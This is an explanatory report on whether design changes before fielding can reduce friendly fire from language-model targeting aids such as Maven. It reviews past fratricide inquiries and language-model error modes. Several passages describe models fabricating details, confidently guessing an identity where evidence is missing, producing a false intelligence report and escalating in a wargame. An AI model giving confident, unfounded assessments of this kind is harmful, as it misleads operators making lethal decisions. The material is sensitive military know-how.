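# Whether Design Changes Before Fielding Can Reduce the Risk of Friendly Fire from Language-Model Targeting

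## Friendly fire and the place of language models in targeting

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces by someone trying to hit the enemy. This definition is narrower than everyday use because it excludes deliberately shooting a comrade, which is a crime, and a rifle going off during cleaning, which is an accident. It also excludes mistaken attacks on civilians, which armed forces usually classify as collateral damage. The distinction between troops and civilians matters when designing safeguards, because a friendly aircraft can carry a transponder and a friendly platoon can report its position, but a school can do neither.

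Nobody has good numbers on friendly fire casualties. The Oxford Companion to American Military History puts them at between 2 and 25 percent of all casualties in America's wars, a wide range that mostly reflects poor records. Some of these attacks are errors of position, in which the crew knows who is where but the shell lands in the wrong place. Others are errors of identification, in which the crew mistakes a friend for an enemy. Accurate weapons and satellite navigation have made errors of position less common, but errors of identification persist, particularly in fast battles with several nations' troops mixed together. Software that labels objects could plausibly prevent or cause errors of identification.

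Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, came into use in targeting in late 2024. Critics expect that such a model will eventually contribute to the deaths of troops on its own side. It is hard to study directly whether design changes made before a system enters service can lower that risk, because no public investigation has yet attributed a friendly-fire incident to a language model. The available evidence is indirect and comes from older automated weapons, tests of models on other tasks, and experiments with people.

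### The targeting chain

Most attacks follow roughly the same steps, called the targeting chain: detect an object, identify it, choose a weapon, approve the strike and fire. When an aircraft approaches a warship, the ship's radar detects it and the combat system opens a track, a record of that one object with its position, speed and an assigned identity such as friend, hostile or unknown. From then on, the crew mostly works with the track rather than the aircraft itself. If the identity in the record is wrong, the crew can follow procedure at every later step and still attack a friendly aircraft.

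Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a check on that record. The ship sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft sends a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no valid reply, the aircraft may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder or an outdated code, so IFF cannot prove that an aircraft is hostile.

Tactical data links are radio networks over which ships, aircraft and ground stations automatically exchange tracks. They let a crew see an object its own sensors have missed, along with the identity another unit gave it. Wrong identities spread as quickly as correct ones, and when an operator sees the same label from two sources, both may be repeating a single judgement.

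The firing decision is the step at which a person or machine commits a weapon to a target. A decision-support system is software that provides information or recommendations while a person formally makes the decision. Nearly all the public evidence on language models in targeting concerns these systems.

### What the language model does in Maven

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses to view intelligence and plan strikes. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Pentagon official put the number of users above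 100,000 in September 2026, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

Maven uses more than one kind of AI. Its computer-vision models, which developers train on labelled images to recognise particular kinds of object, scan satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst confirms or rejects each label. Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are old and don't measure how well a language model works.

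The language model works with sensor output and written material. An analyst can type a question in ordinary English and get an answer drawn from the platform's data, or upload documents and ask about those. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that a model can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. He said it can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft courses of action, which are outline plans for a commander to choose between. In a demonstration that Palantir published in March 2026, Maven received detections from drone sensors and an AI agent suggested next steps. Palantir was presenting its own product, but the demonstration is consistent with Batir's account.

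Accounts differ on how close this brings a language model to choosing targets. *AI in Iran*, from the defence market-analysis firm Forecast International, describes Anthropic's model Claude as a late addition that coordinated Maven's other modules and did not itself recommend targets, though it calls its description of the system somewhat speculative. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, by benvanroo, a defence-AI founder who once worked in the Maven programme, also describes Claude as an addition to a working platform, with separate programs to process images and match weapons to targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a role closer to target selection, in which commanders use the combined system to list radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and get a new list minutes after a strike. These accounts can all be true, because a language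 model may turn a typed request into a database query while an older program does the ranking. Which component does which task is not public, but it matters for friendly fire because a ranking program and a language model fail in different ways.

Maven also holds the locations of friendly forces and proposes which friendly unit should carry out a strike. A model on this platform that summarises the battlefield will therefore summarise friendly forces as well as enemy ones.

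The language model used in Maven changed during 2026. Claude was the only one when CSIS wrote, but it was then removed after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users were comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, listed the Pentagon's current choices as xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that whoever builds an application picks its model (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have reasons to describe the switch as painless, and neither specified which model serves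 which function in Maven. If Maven now uses several models, a commander can infer little about the one in use by autumn from an error rate measured on another in spring.

### The Iran war and the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count that puts the total above 13,000 in 38 days. These figures cover strikes in which Maven played some part, and nobody has published how many of them involved a language model.

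Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ordinary working hours, staff time per strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds, too little for the checking a person used to do. There is far less evidence on accuracy than on speed. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that no evidence shows that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

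On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. The strike was civilian harm, not fratricide, but it is included here because it is the most closely examined case of a wrong target in a campaign that relied on Maven, and because reports about it are often unclear about what is known.

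The evidence that the strike on the school relied on old data is reasonably solid. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the preliminary military findings in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing Los Angeles Times reporting, says an analyst noticed the change of use in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Target vetting, an optional step that checks the underlying intelligence, might have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points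 out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

Maven's role is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human mistakes. Bloomberg later cited people involved in the internal review, who said that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff had trusted the platform's recommendations too much. The source used here for Bloomberg's account is EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a thin second-hand summary. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, also calls the strike a human error but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped with tracking, modelling or weapon selection. That is an informed inference from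 how the US military works, without documentary evidence.

No role for a language model has been established. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Forecast International contradicts this. A site can appear on Maven's list because a database labels it a military facility, without a language model being involved. benvanroo suggests that a model may have turned decade-old data into a confident paragraph that omitted the date a plain table would have shown, but admits to not knowing whether this happened. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Even publication may not settle the matter, because an inquiry cannot reconstruct a model's contribution if nobody logged it. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that after US strikes in Iraq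 in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part.

Some of this applies to friendly fire. At Minab, a stale record misidentified a school, even though the building had been in the same place for years. A platoon moves, so its reported position can be out of date within ten minutes. But a platoon also has radios and perhaps a transponder, so an attacker can query it directly, which was never possible with the school.

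### Hours, minutes and seconds

How much a safeguard can do depends heavily on the time available, and three settings differ enough to need separate treatment.

Deliberate strike planning takes hours or days. In the traditional US sequence, according to Forecast International, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, the commander decides, and planners turn the result into orders up to two days before the strikes. Staff have time to pull fresh imagery or radio a unit. Most public information about Maven in Iran concerns this kind of planning. Strikes deep in enemy territory also tend to have few friendly troops nearby, which is one reason a large air campaign can harm many civilians but cause little fratricide.

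When troops under fire request support from aircraft or artillery, there are only minutes to respond. The enemy may be a few hundred metres away, so friendly troops are almost always close to the aim point, and both sides move while the request is in transit. A language model could help by condensing radio traffic or turning a spoken request into a standard form. But if it gave the caller's coordinates as the enemy's even once, the strike could hit the troops who requested it.

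An air defence crew that may be facing an incoming missile has only seconds to read the track, check IFF and decide. benvanroo notes that a language model needs seconds to process a single image, while a dedicated detector handles more than 80 frames a second. A language model is therefore too slow to help much in the last moments. It would influence the decision earlier, for instance through a briefing that leads the crew to expect an attack from a certain direction. Because air defence has a long history of automation and friendly fire, it supplies much of the evidence about fratricide by automated systems, but it supplies almost no evidence about language models.

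A check that takes five minutes is cheap in strike planning, awkward in ground support and useless in air defence.

### A simple formula for the risk

The risk in any of these settings comes down to three quantities:

**Expected attacks on friends = N × m × r**

N is the number of friendly objects the system assesses, m is the chance that it labels a given one hostile, and r is the chance that such an error gets past every later check and ends in an attack. Better models and testing mainly lower m, while IFF, data links and human review mainly lower r.

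Take an invented case. Over a campaign a system assesses 10,000 friendly vehicles and aircraft, labels one in a thousand as hostile, and later checks miss one in twenty of those errors:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5

The system labels ten friendly objects as hostile, and an average of 0.5 attacks follow, or one for every two campaigns of this size. If engineers halve m to 0.0005, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.25. But if the faster system then assesses twice as many friendly objects, the extra assessments cancel the improvement and the expected number returns to 0.5.

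This is no remote possibility, because more throughput is the main thing that armed forces have bought. benvanroo cites a targeting officer who could process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. If friendly objects pass through at the same higher rate, m × r has to fall by more than 60 percent just to keep the number of attacks per hour where it was. (N counts friends who come under assessment, so the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran are not a value for N. Nobody has published one.)

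The formula treats the three numbers as independent, but in practice they move together. Going faster raises N and also leaves reviewers less time, which raises r. In the invented case, if doubling the pace also doubles r to 0.1, the expected number is 1.0, twice the starting figure, even though the model makes half as many mistakes. In addition, r has to be the survival rate of the errors the system actually makes, which may also be the hardest for reviewers to catch. As Minab shows, when reviewers rely on the same stale record as the software, r for that error is close to 1, however many people sign off.

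An average also hides clustering. Half an attack per campaign could mean one isolated incident in every second campaign, or nineteen campaigns with none and a twentieth in which a single corrupted position feed leads to ten attacks in an afternoon. The formula gives the same result for both, but a fix for isolated incidents might do nothing to prevent the cluster.

Neither m nor r is publicly known for language models in targeting. benvanroo guesses that a language model adds 5 to 8 percent to the accuracy of a targeting decision, but calls the figure illustrative and complains that the AI companies have published nothing on how well their models perform at targeting.

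## What caused recent friendly-fire shootdowns and what was fixed afterwards

Military inquiries have reconstructed several older shootdowns almost minute by minute, including how a friendly aircraft was mistaken for an enemy and why nobody stopped the shot. No investigation has found AI to be a cause of any case below, and the two most recent remain unexplained. The cases apply to language models mainly through the later steps of the targeting chain, because a crew with a wrong label on its screen faces much the same problem whatever produced the label.

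### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters were part of the same operation enforcing a no-fly zone, and the weather was clear. A pilot looking at the helicopters, not software, classified them as hostile.

The F-15 pilots had picked up a slow, low contact on radar and queried it by IFF in two modes. They got no friendly reply in Mode I because the helicopters were sending the wrong code for the zone, and the controllers responsible for the helicopters had not told the crews it was wrong. In Mode IV, which is encrypted, a friendly reply appeared briefly and then vanished, and investigators never found out why. So the lead pilot flew past to look, at about 450 knots, some 500 feet above the helicopters and 1,000 feet to one side. He reported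 two Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had American flags painted on them, but they also carried fuel tanks on stub wings, and Hinds have stub wings for their weapons. Nobody had told the pilots that Black Hawks in the operation often carried these tanks. The second pilot made his own pass and radioed "Tally 2", but he later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

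Controllers aboard a radar aircraft were supervising all this. They had marked the Black Hawks as friendly that morning, then removed the symbols after the helicopters disappeared behind mountains. Before the shots, IFF returns and a friendly symbol reappeared on some of their screens. One controller acknowledged the report of Hinds and asked his superior whether he was listening. The superior said he was but gave no guidance. The helicopter crews were on another radio frequency and heard none of it.

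In the eight minutes between the first radar report and the first missile, an electronic check, two visual checks and a supervising crew all failed. Removing automated classification from the targeting chain therefore does not eliminate fratricide. But one case is not enough to tell whether people make this mistake more or less often than software. Over the previous three years, the same operation had managed about 27,000 fixed-wing and 1,400 helicopter flights in the zone.

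### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, classifies radar tracks automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although their crews had no assigned role against aircraft. The crews had orders to defend against ballistic missiles and could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

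The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The main public source, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry and gives an unusually clear account of the loss. The Patriot computer compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria for hostile missiles. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in use around the world. When the Tornado began its descent, its path met these criteria, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.

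The Patriot crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply. One of the software's criteria was the lack of a reply, so it counted that as evidence of an enemy, which IFF cannot provide. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The two airmen did not know it had failed, so they could not use the procedures for flying home without a working transponder.

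The battery also lacked a second IFF check because it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although if the Tornado's transponder had no power, it might not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Its crew saw little of the wider air picture, in which the Tornado might have been recognisable as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

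The crew had about a minute to respond after the first warning. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. They fired, but the board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The American inquiry reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports Central Command's finding that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

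Less is public about the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. A Patriot missile killed its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shootdowns. According to its public summary, which doesn't give aircraft types, Patriot classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked another US fighter and the pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

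The panel judged Patriot a substantial success against enemy missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The panel estimated that the some 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

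Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but Patriot made only eleven engagements, nine against real missiles and two, or nearly one in five, against friendly aircraft. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about one engagement in 450. The panel said that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

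The panel recommended more operator involvement and control. SpaceNews summarised the criticism as too much autonomy for the Patriot, which only loosely describes the Tornado shootdown because a Patriot crew decided to fire. The crew had a minute to decide, and the display showed almost nothing that contradicted the aircraft's label.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

At about 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew had just ejected. The second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the carrier's strike group. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year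 later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives one of the fullest accounts of the findings.

Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. It was in charge of air defence for the whole carrier group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning the evening's strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times reports that one officer told investigators the group had sailed together for only two days of joint training, and had worked through a list of exercises without time to repeat what went wrong.

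Several sources of information about friendly aircraft had become unreliable:

- Link 16, the tactical data link between the ships and jets, had been dropping out for days. That evening it was down for about three hours.
- The ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults. Sometimes it displayed old replies, sometimes it omitted replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode, and sometimes it failed to match replies to the tracks that the ships share.
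- The crew had reduced the cover of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites a second-hand figure of 11 identification-system breakdowns a day. If that figure is roughly right, breakdowns had become so routine that another would hardly have seemed worth reporting.

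Operators on Gettysburg changed shift while the jets were returning, and the new watch team did not know that IFF was down, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Houthis had struck back sooner than expected, and commanders had switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, a change that surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on board then came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. When two more appeared, the crew tagged them as unknown. The crew also assumed that IFF was working, so an unknown track heading for the carrier looked to them like a missile.

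A lawyer on the carrier group's staff was among the first to see the mistake, when friendly markings appeared on the supposed missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and for almost five minutes the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire. An earlier order could hardly have saved the first jet, since the warning and the shots came within about a minute of each other. It might have prevented the second launch, and investigators thought the admiral in command should have stepped in to stop it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The ship was also tracking a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

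Investigators mostly blamed the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They also found that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shot. Even if they did, information spread across a dozen consoles and several ships is of little use to a captain who has not received it, and the investigators wrote that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

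U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions poor training, backup and cohesion but not the faulty equipment. Someone who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that the software had worked properly.

### Repairs and the missing proof

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and for engineers to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure set off a cockpit warning. Both changes address the fault the board found, and the Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the work was under way.

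For Patriot, the Defense Science Board asked the Army to fix Mode IV, connect batteries better to other air defences and give operators more control. It also suggested safe return corridors for aircraft. Testing such changes realistically is difficult. Patriot evaluators wanted simulators that could present a battalion with representative numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, but in one later operational test they had only one simulator and could test only one battery at a time. They could therefore learn little about confusion between batteries, which contributed to the 2003 shootdowns.

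The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the Gettysburg shootdown on deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that connects radar, tracks and weapons on its cruisers and destroyers. It has also started 15 training initiatives. Officials told TWZ and other reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems existed "across the board", including on ships other than cruisers. They said contractors had quickly corrected the software, but the wider repair was still in progress. One senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

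Money spent and courses started measure effort. Better evidence would be the number of IFF failures per ship per day before and after the repairs, or the results of an exercise in which jets return to a carrier during a simulated missile attack while one identification system is secretly switched off. The Navy has not published either kind of evidence.

Nor would a quiet period prove much. The Red Sea fighting had gone on for about 14 months when Gettysburg fired. If such a shootdown happens on average once in 14 months of fighting of that intensity, and at random, the chance of none in the next 14 months is about 37 percent even without any repairs. (One event is a poor basis for a rate, so the true chance could be well above or below that.)

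### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The phrase "air defences" could refer to ground-based systems or aircraft, and many people assumed a Patriot battery had fired.

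Within days, news reports suggested that a piloted aircraft had shot down the F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode who said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was the leading suspect. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three anonymous sources, that a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. If genuine, the footage in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) appears to show an attack from close enough to recognise the target by eye.

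A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the episode was "perplexing", because allied pilots learn to query IFF first and then check visually. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. By September, Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses but did not explain how they happened, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

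New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the shootdown to AI before investigators had published anything, and treated a Patriot as the more likely cause. If the later reports are right, the incident is more like the Black Hawk shootdown than the Tornado one. No finding so far supports the claim that AI caused it.

Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. Slayton (2026), *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the pilot is in good condition and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a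 pilot's mistake, a wrong track from a data link or a software fault. A full investigation is continuing.

### Which causes a designer could have removed

The Kuwait and Hormuz cases can't be categorized until someone publishes a cause. For the older cases, the table sorts causes into three groups: those that a design change before fielding could have removed, those that testing could have revealed, and those that arose in operation. The inquiries did not use these categories, and some causes could fit in more than one.

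| Case | Design change before fielding | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Helicopter radios that could not reach the fighters | Pilots' failure to recognise a Black Hawk with fuel tanks | Wrong IFF code; no flight times or routes in the fighters' orders; controllers who did not intervene |
| Patriot, 2003 | Overly broad missile criteria; largely automatic operation; no cockpit warning for some IFF failures | Weak Mode IV; false alarms among dense friendly traffic | Missing Mode 1 codes and communications equipment; a return route that ignored Patriot positions |
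| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF that could fail without the watch team knowing | IFF software fault shared across ships | Little time with the group; poor shift handover; unheeded ceasefire calls |

The overly broad missile criteria are the clearest design fault. The British board wanted criteria that matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. With those criteria, a battery would be less likely to fire at a descending Tornado but more likely to ignore a missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought. Designers can make the criteria easy to change for each theatre, but someone there still has to choose them.

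Technical changes could also partly address some operational lapses. A Patriot computer could be programmed not to treat the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that an aircraft is hostile while the computer's Mode 1 codes are missing. A cruiser's display could show every operator, including those who have just come on shift, that IFF is faulty. Neither change would have given Gettysburg more days operating with its carrier. After the Gettysburg shootdown, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk the group had accumulated from the combination of poor equipment and limited proficiency.

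It is harder to say how much risk any one repair removes. In the Tornado case, the board was definite that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it said only that most other factors contributed. Inquiries also start with the rare cases in which a fault led to a shootdown. If Gettysburg's identification systems did break down 11 times a day, nearly all of those failures harmed nobody, and the inquiry cannot show how the harmless ones differed.

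The record on testing is the most discouraging. Many training exercises before 2003 had shown that Mode IV performed poorly, but the armed forces still used it in the war. The Defense Science Board wrote that it was puzzled why the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

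## Which language-model errors could lead to friendly fire

A language model can give a track the wrong label in ways that older combat software cannot, and some critics think these errors make a friendly-fire incident certain. The most detailed version of that argument is *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* (2026), an essay on a personal blog with the layout of an article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. Its author evaluated AI for directing a carrier's air defence in the early 1990s and concluded that nobody could test it well enough to trust it with firing decisions. The case against language models comes down to four premises:

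1. The errors belong to the technology, so better engineering will not remove them.
2. They appear in the conditions that produce friendly fire, such as missing data and time pressure.
3. Testing cannot put a limit on how often they happen.
4. The people supervising the system will not catch them in time.

If all four are true, an incident will eventually happen. The essay calls this "not a risk to be managed" but a timeline that decisions made now will shorten or lengthen. That largely concedes that the risk can be managed, since the risk would be small if decisions could delay an incident for a century. The essay also proposes remedies, such as keeping the model out of fast firing decisions, which would be pointless if nothing helped.

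People with very different interests have questioned the reliability of generative AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls it a flawed technology that fabricates outputs and is often only about 50 percent accurate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Neither statement shows that the errors are permanent. Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, which suggests he thinks they can improve. Accuracy also depends heavily on the task, so Khlaaf's figure is little guide to how well a model would assess a radar track.

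### A returning jet with an out-of-date code

The essay's main example is an F/A-18 returning to its carrier. A communications failure has interrupted the daily update of IFF codes, so the jet's code does not match the current list. The combat system prompts a language model to assess the track, giving it the aircraft's speed, altitude and bearing, the failed IFF check and the time until the aircraft comes within range. The prompt omits that friendly aircraft are landing from that direction. The model labels the track "probable hostile" with high stated confidence. The operator, who has received fifty correct recommendations in the past hour, approves the shot.

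Most of this example is realistic, as the Gettysburg shootdown showed, although that incident involved no language model. The model's role is the weakest part, because the author assumes, without citing a source, that Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that connects sensors and weapons, would send such a question to a language model.

Response time does not rule out using a language model in an air-defense engagement. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models directed a team of defending drones. A cheap model typically took 2.0 seconds to answer, and a stronger one took 5.7 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, enough time for several such answers.

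### How each error happens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and the software picks one. This calculation does not check whether the text is true. A model summarising the jet's track might therefore write that the pilot ignored two radio calls when nobody had called, because reports about suspicious aircraft often include that statement. Developers can make such fabrications rarer by giving the model the real log. Ordinary software can also catch some of them by comparing each number and event in the summary with the log, but it cannot check a judgement such as "flying aggressively" in the same way.

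In spring 2026, an intelligence report prepared with AI falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began planning a response, as Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) describes. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before forces were due to intercept and board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The story rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the dangerous cargo or the analyst misread a vaguer answer. A crew deciding whether to fire on a jet approaching a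 carrier would have far less time to catch such an error than officials had here.

Filling in missing data is a related error with a different cause. Developers usually tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate a complete answer above a blank. The essay describes this error as the most direct route to fratricide. The model cannot confirm the jet's code, so it supplies a plausible identity when it should report that the evidence is insufficient. The Patriot computer made a similar mistake in 2003 when it treated the Tornado's lack of a reply as a sign that it was an enemy. Engineers could find and rewrite the rule that caused that mistake. A language model contains no such rule, so they can only train or instruct it to answer "unknown" more often, then measure whether it does. It is easier to detect that data is missing than to stop the model from guessing, because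 the combat system has already recorded that the code did not match before anyone consults the model. A few lines of ordinary software can attach that fact to the model's output.

The same question can also get different answers, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. A model that labels the jet hostile in one run out of ten will pass a single test nine times out of ten. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested its effect in a wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran the game ten times per setting:

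| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write out ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The lowest temperature also narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. The changes made escalation rarer, but the countries still escalated under every treatment. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per setting are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

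Lowering the temperature would help less with the jet, because the model would give nearly identical answers to identical inputs, but those answers may all be wrong. If several jets missed the same code update, a model with no randomness could label them all hostile, while a more random one might mislabel only one. Randomness can also help detect errors, because the system can run the same track five times and report any disagreement.

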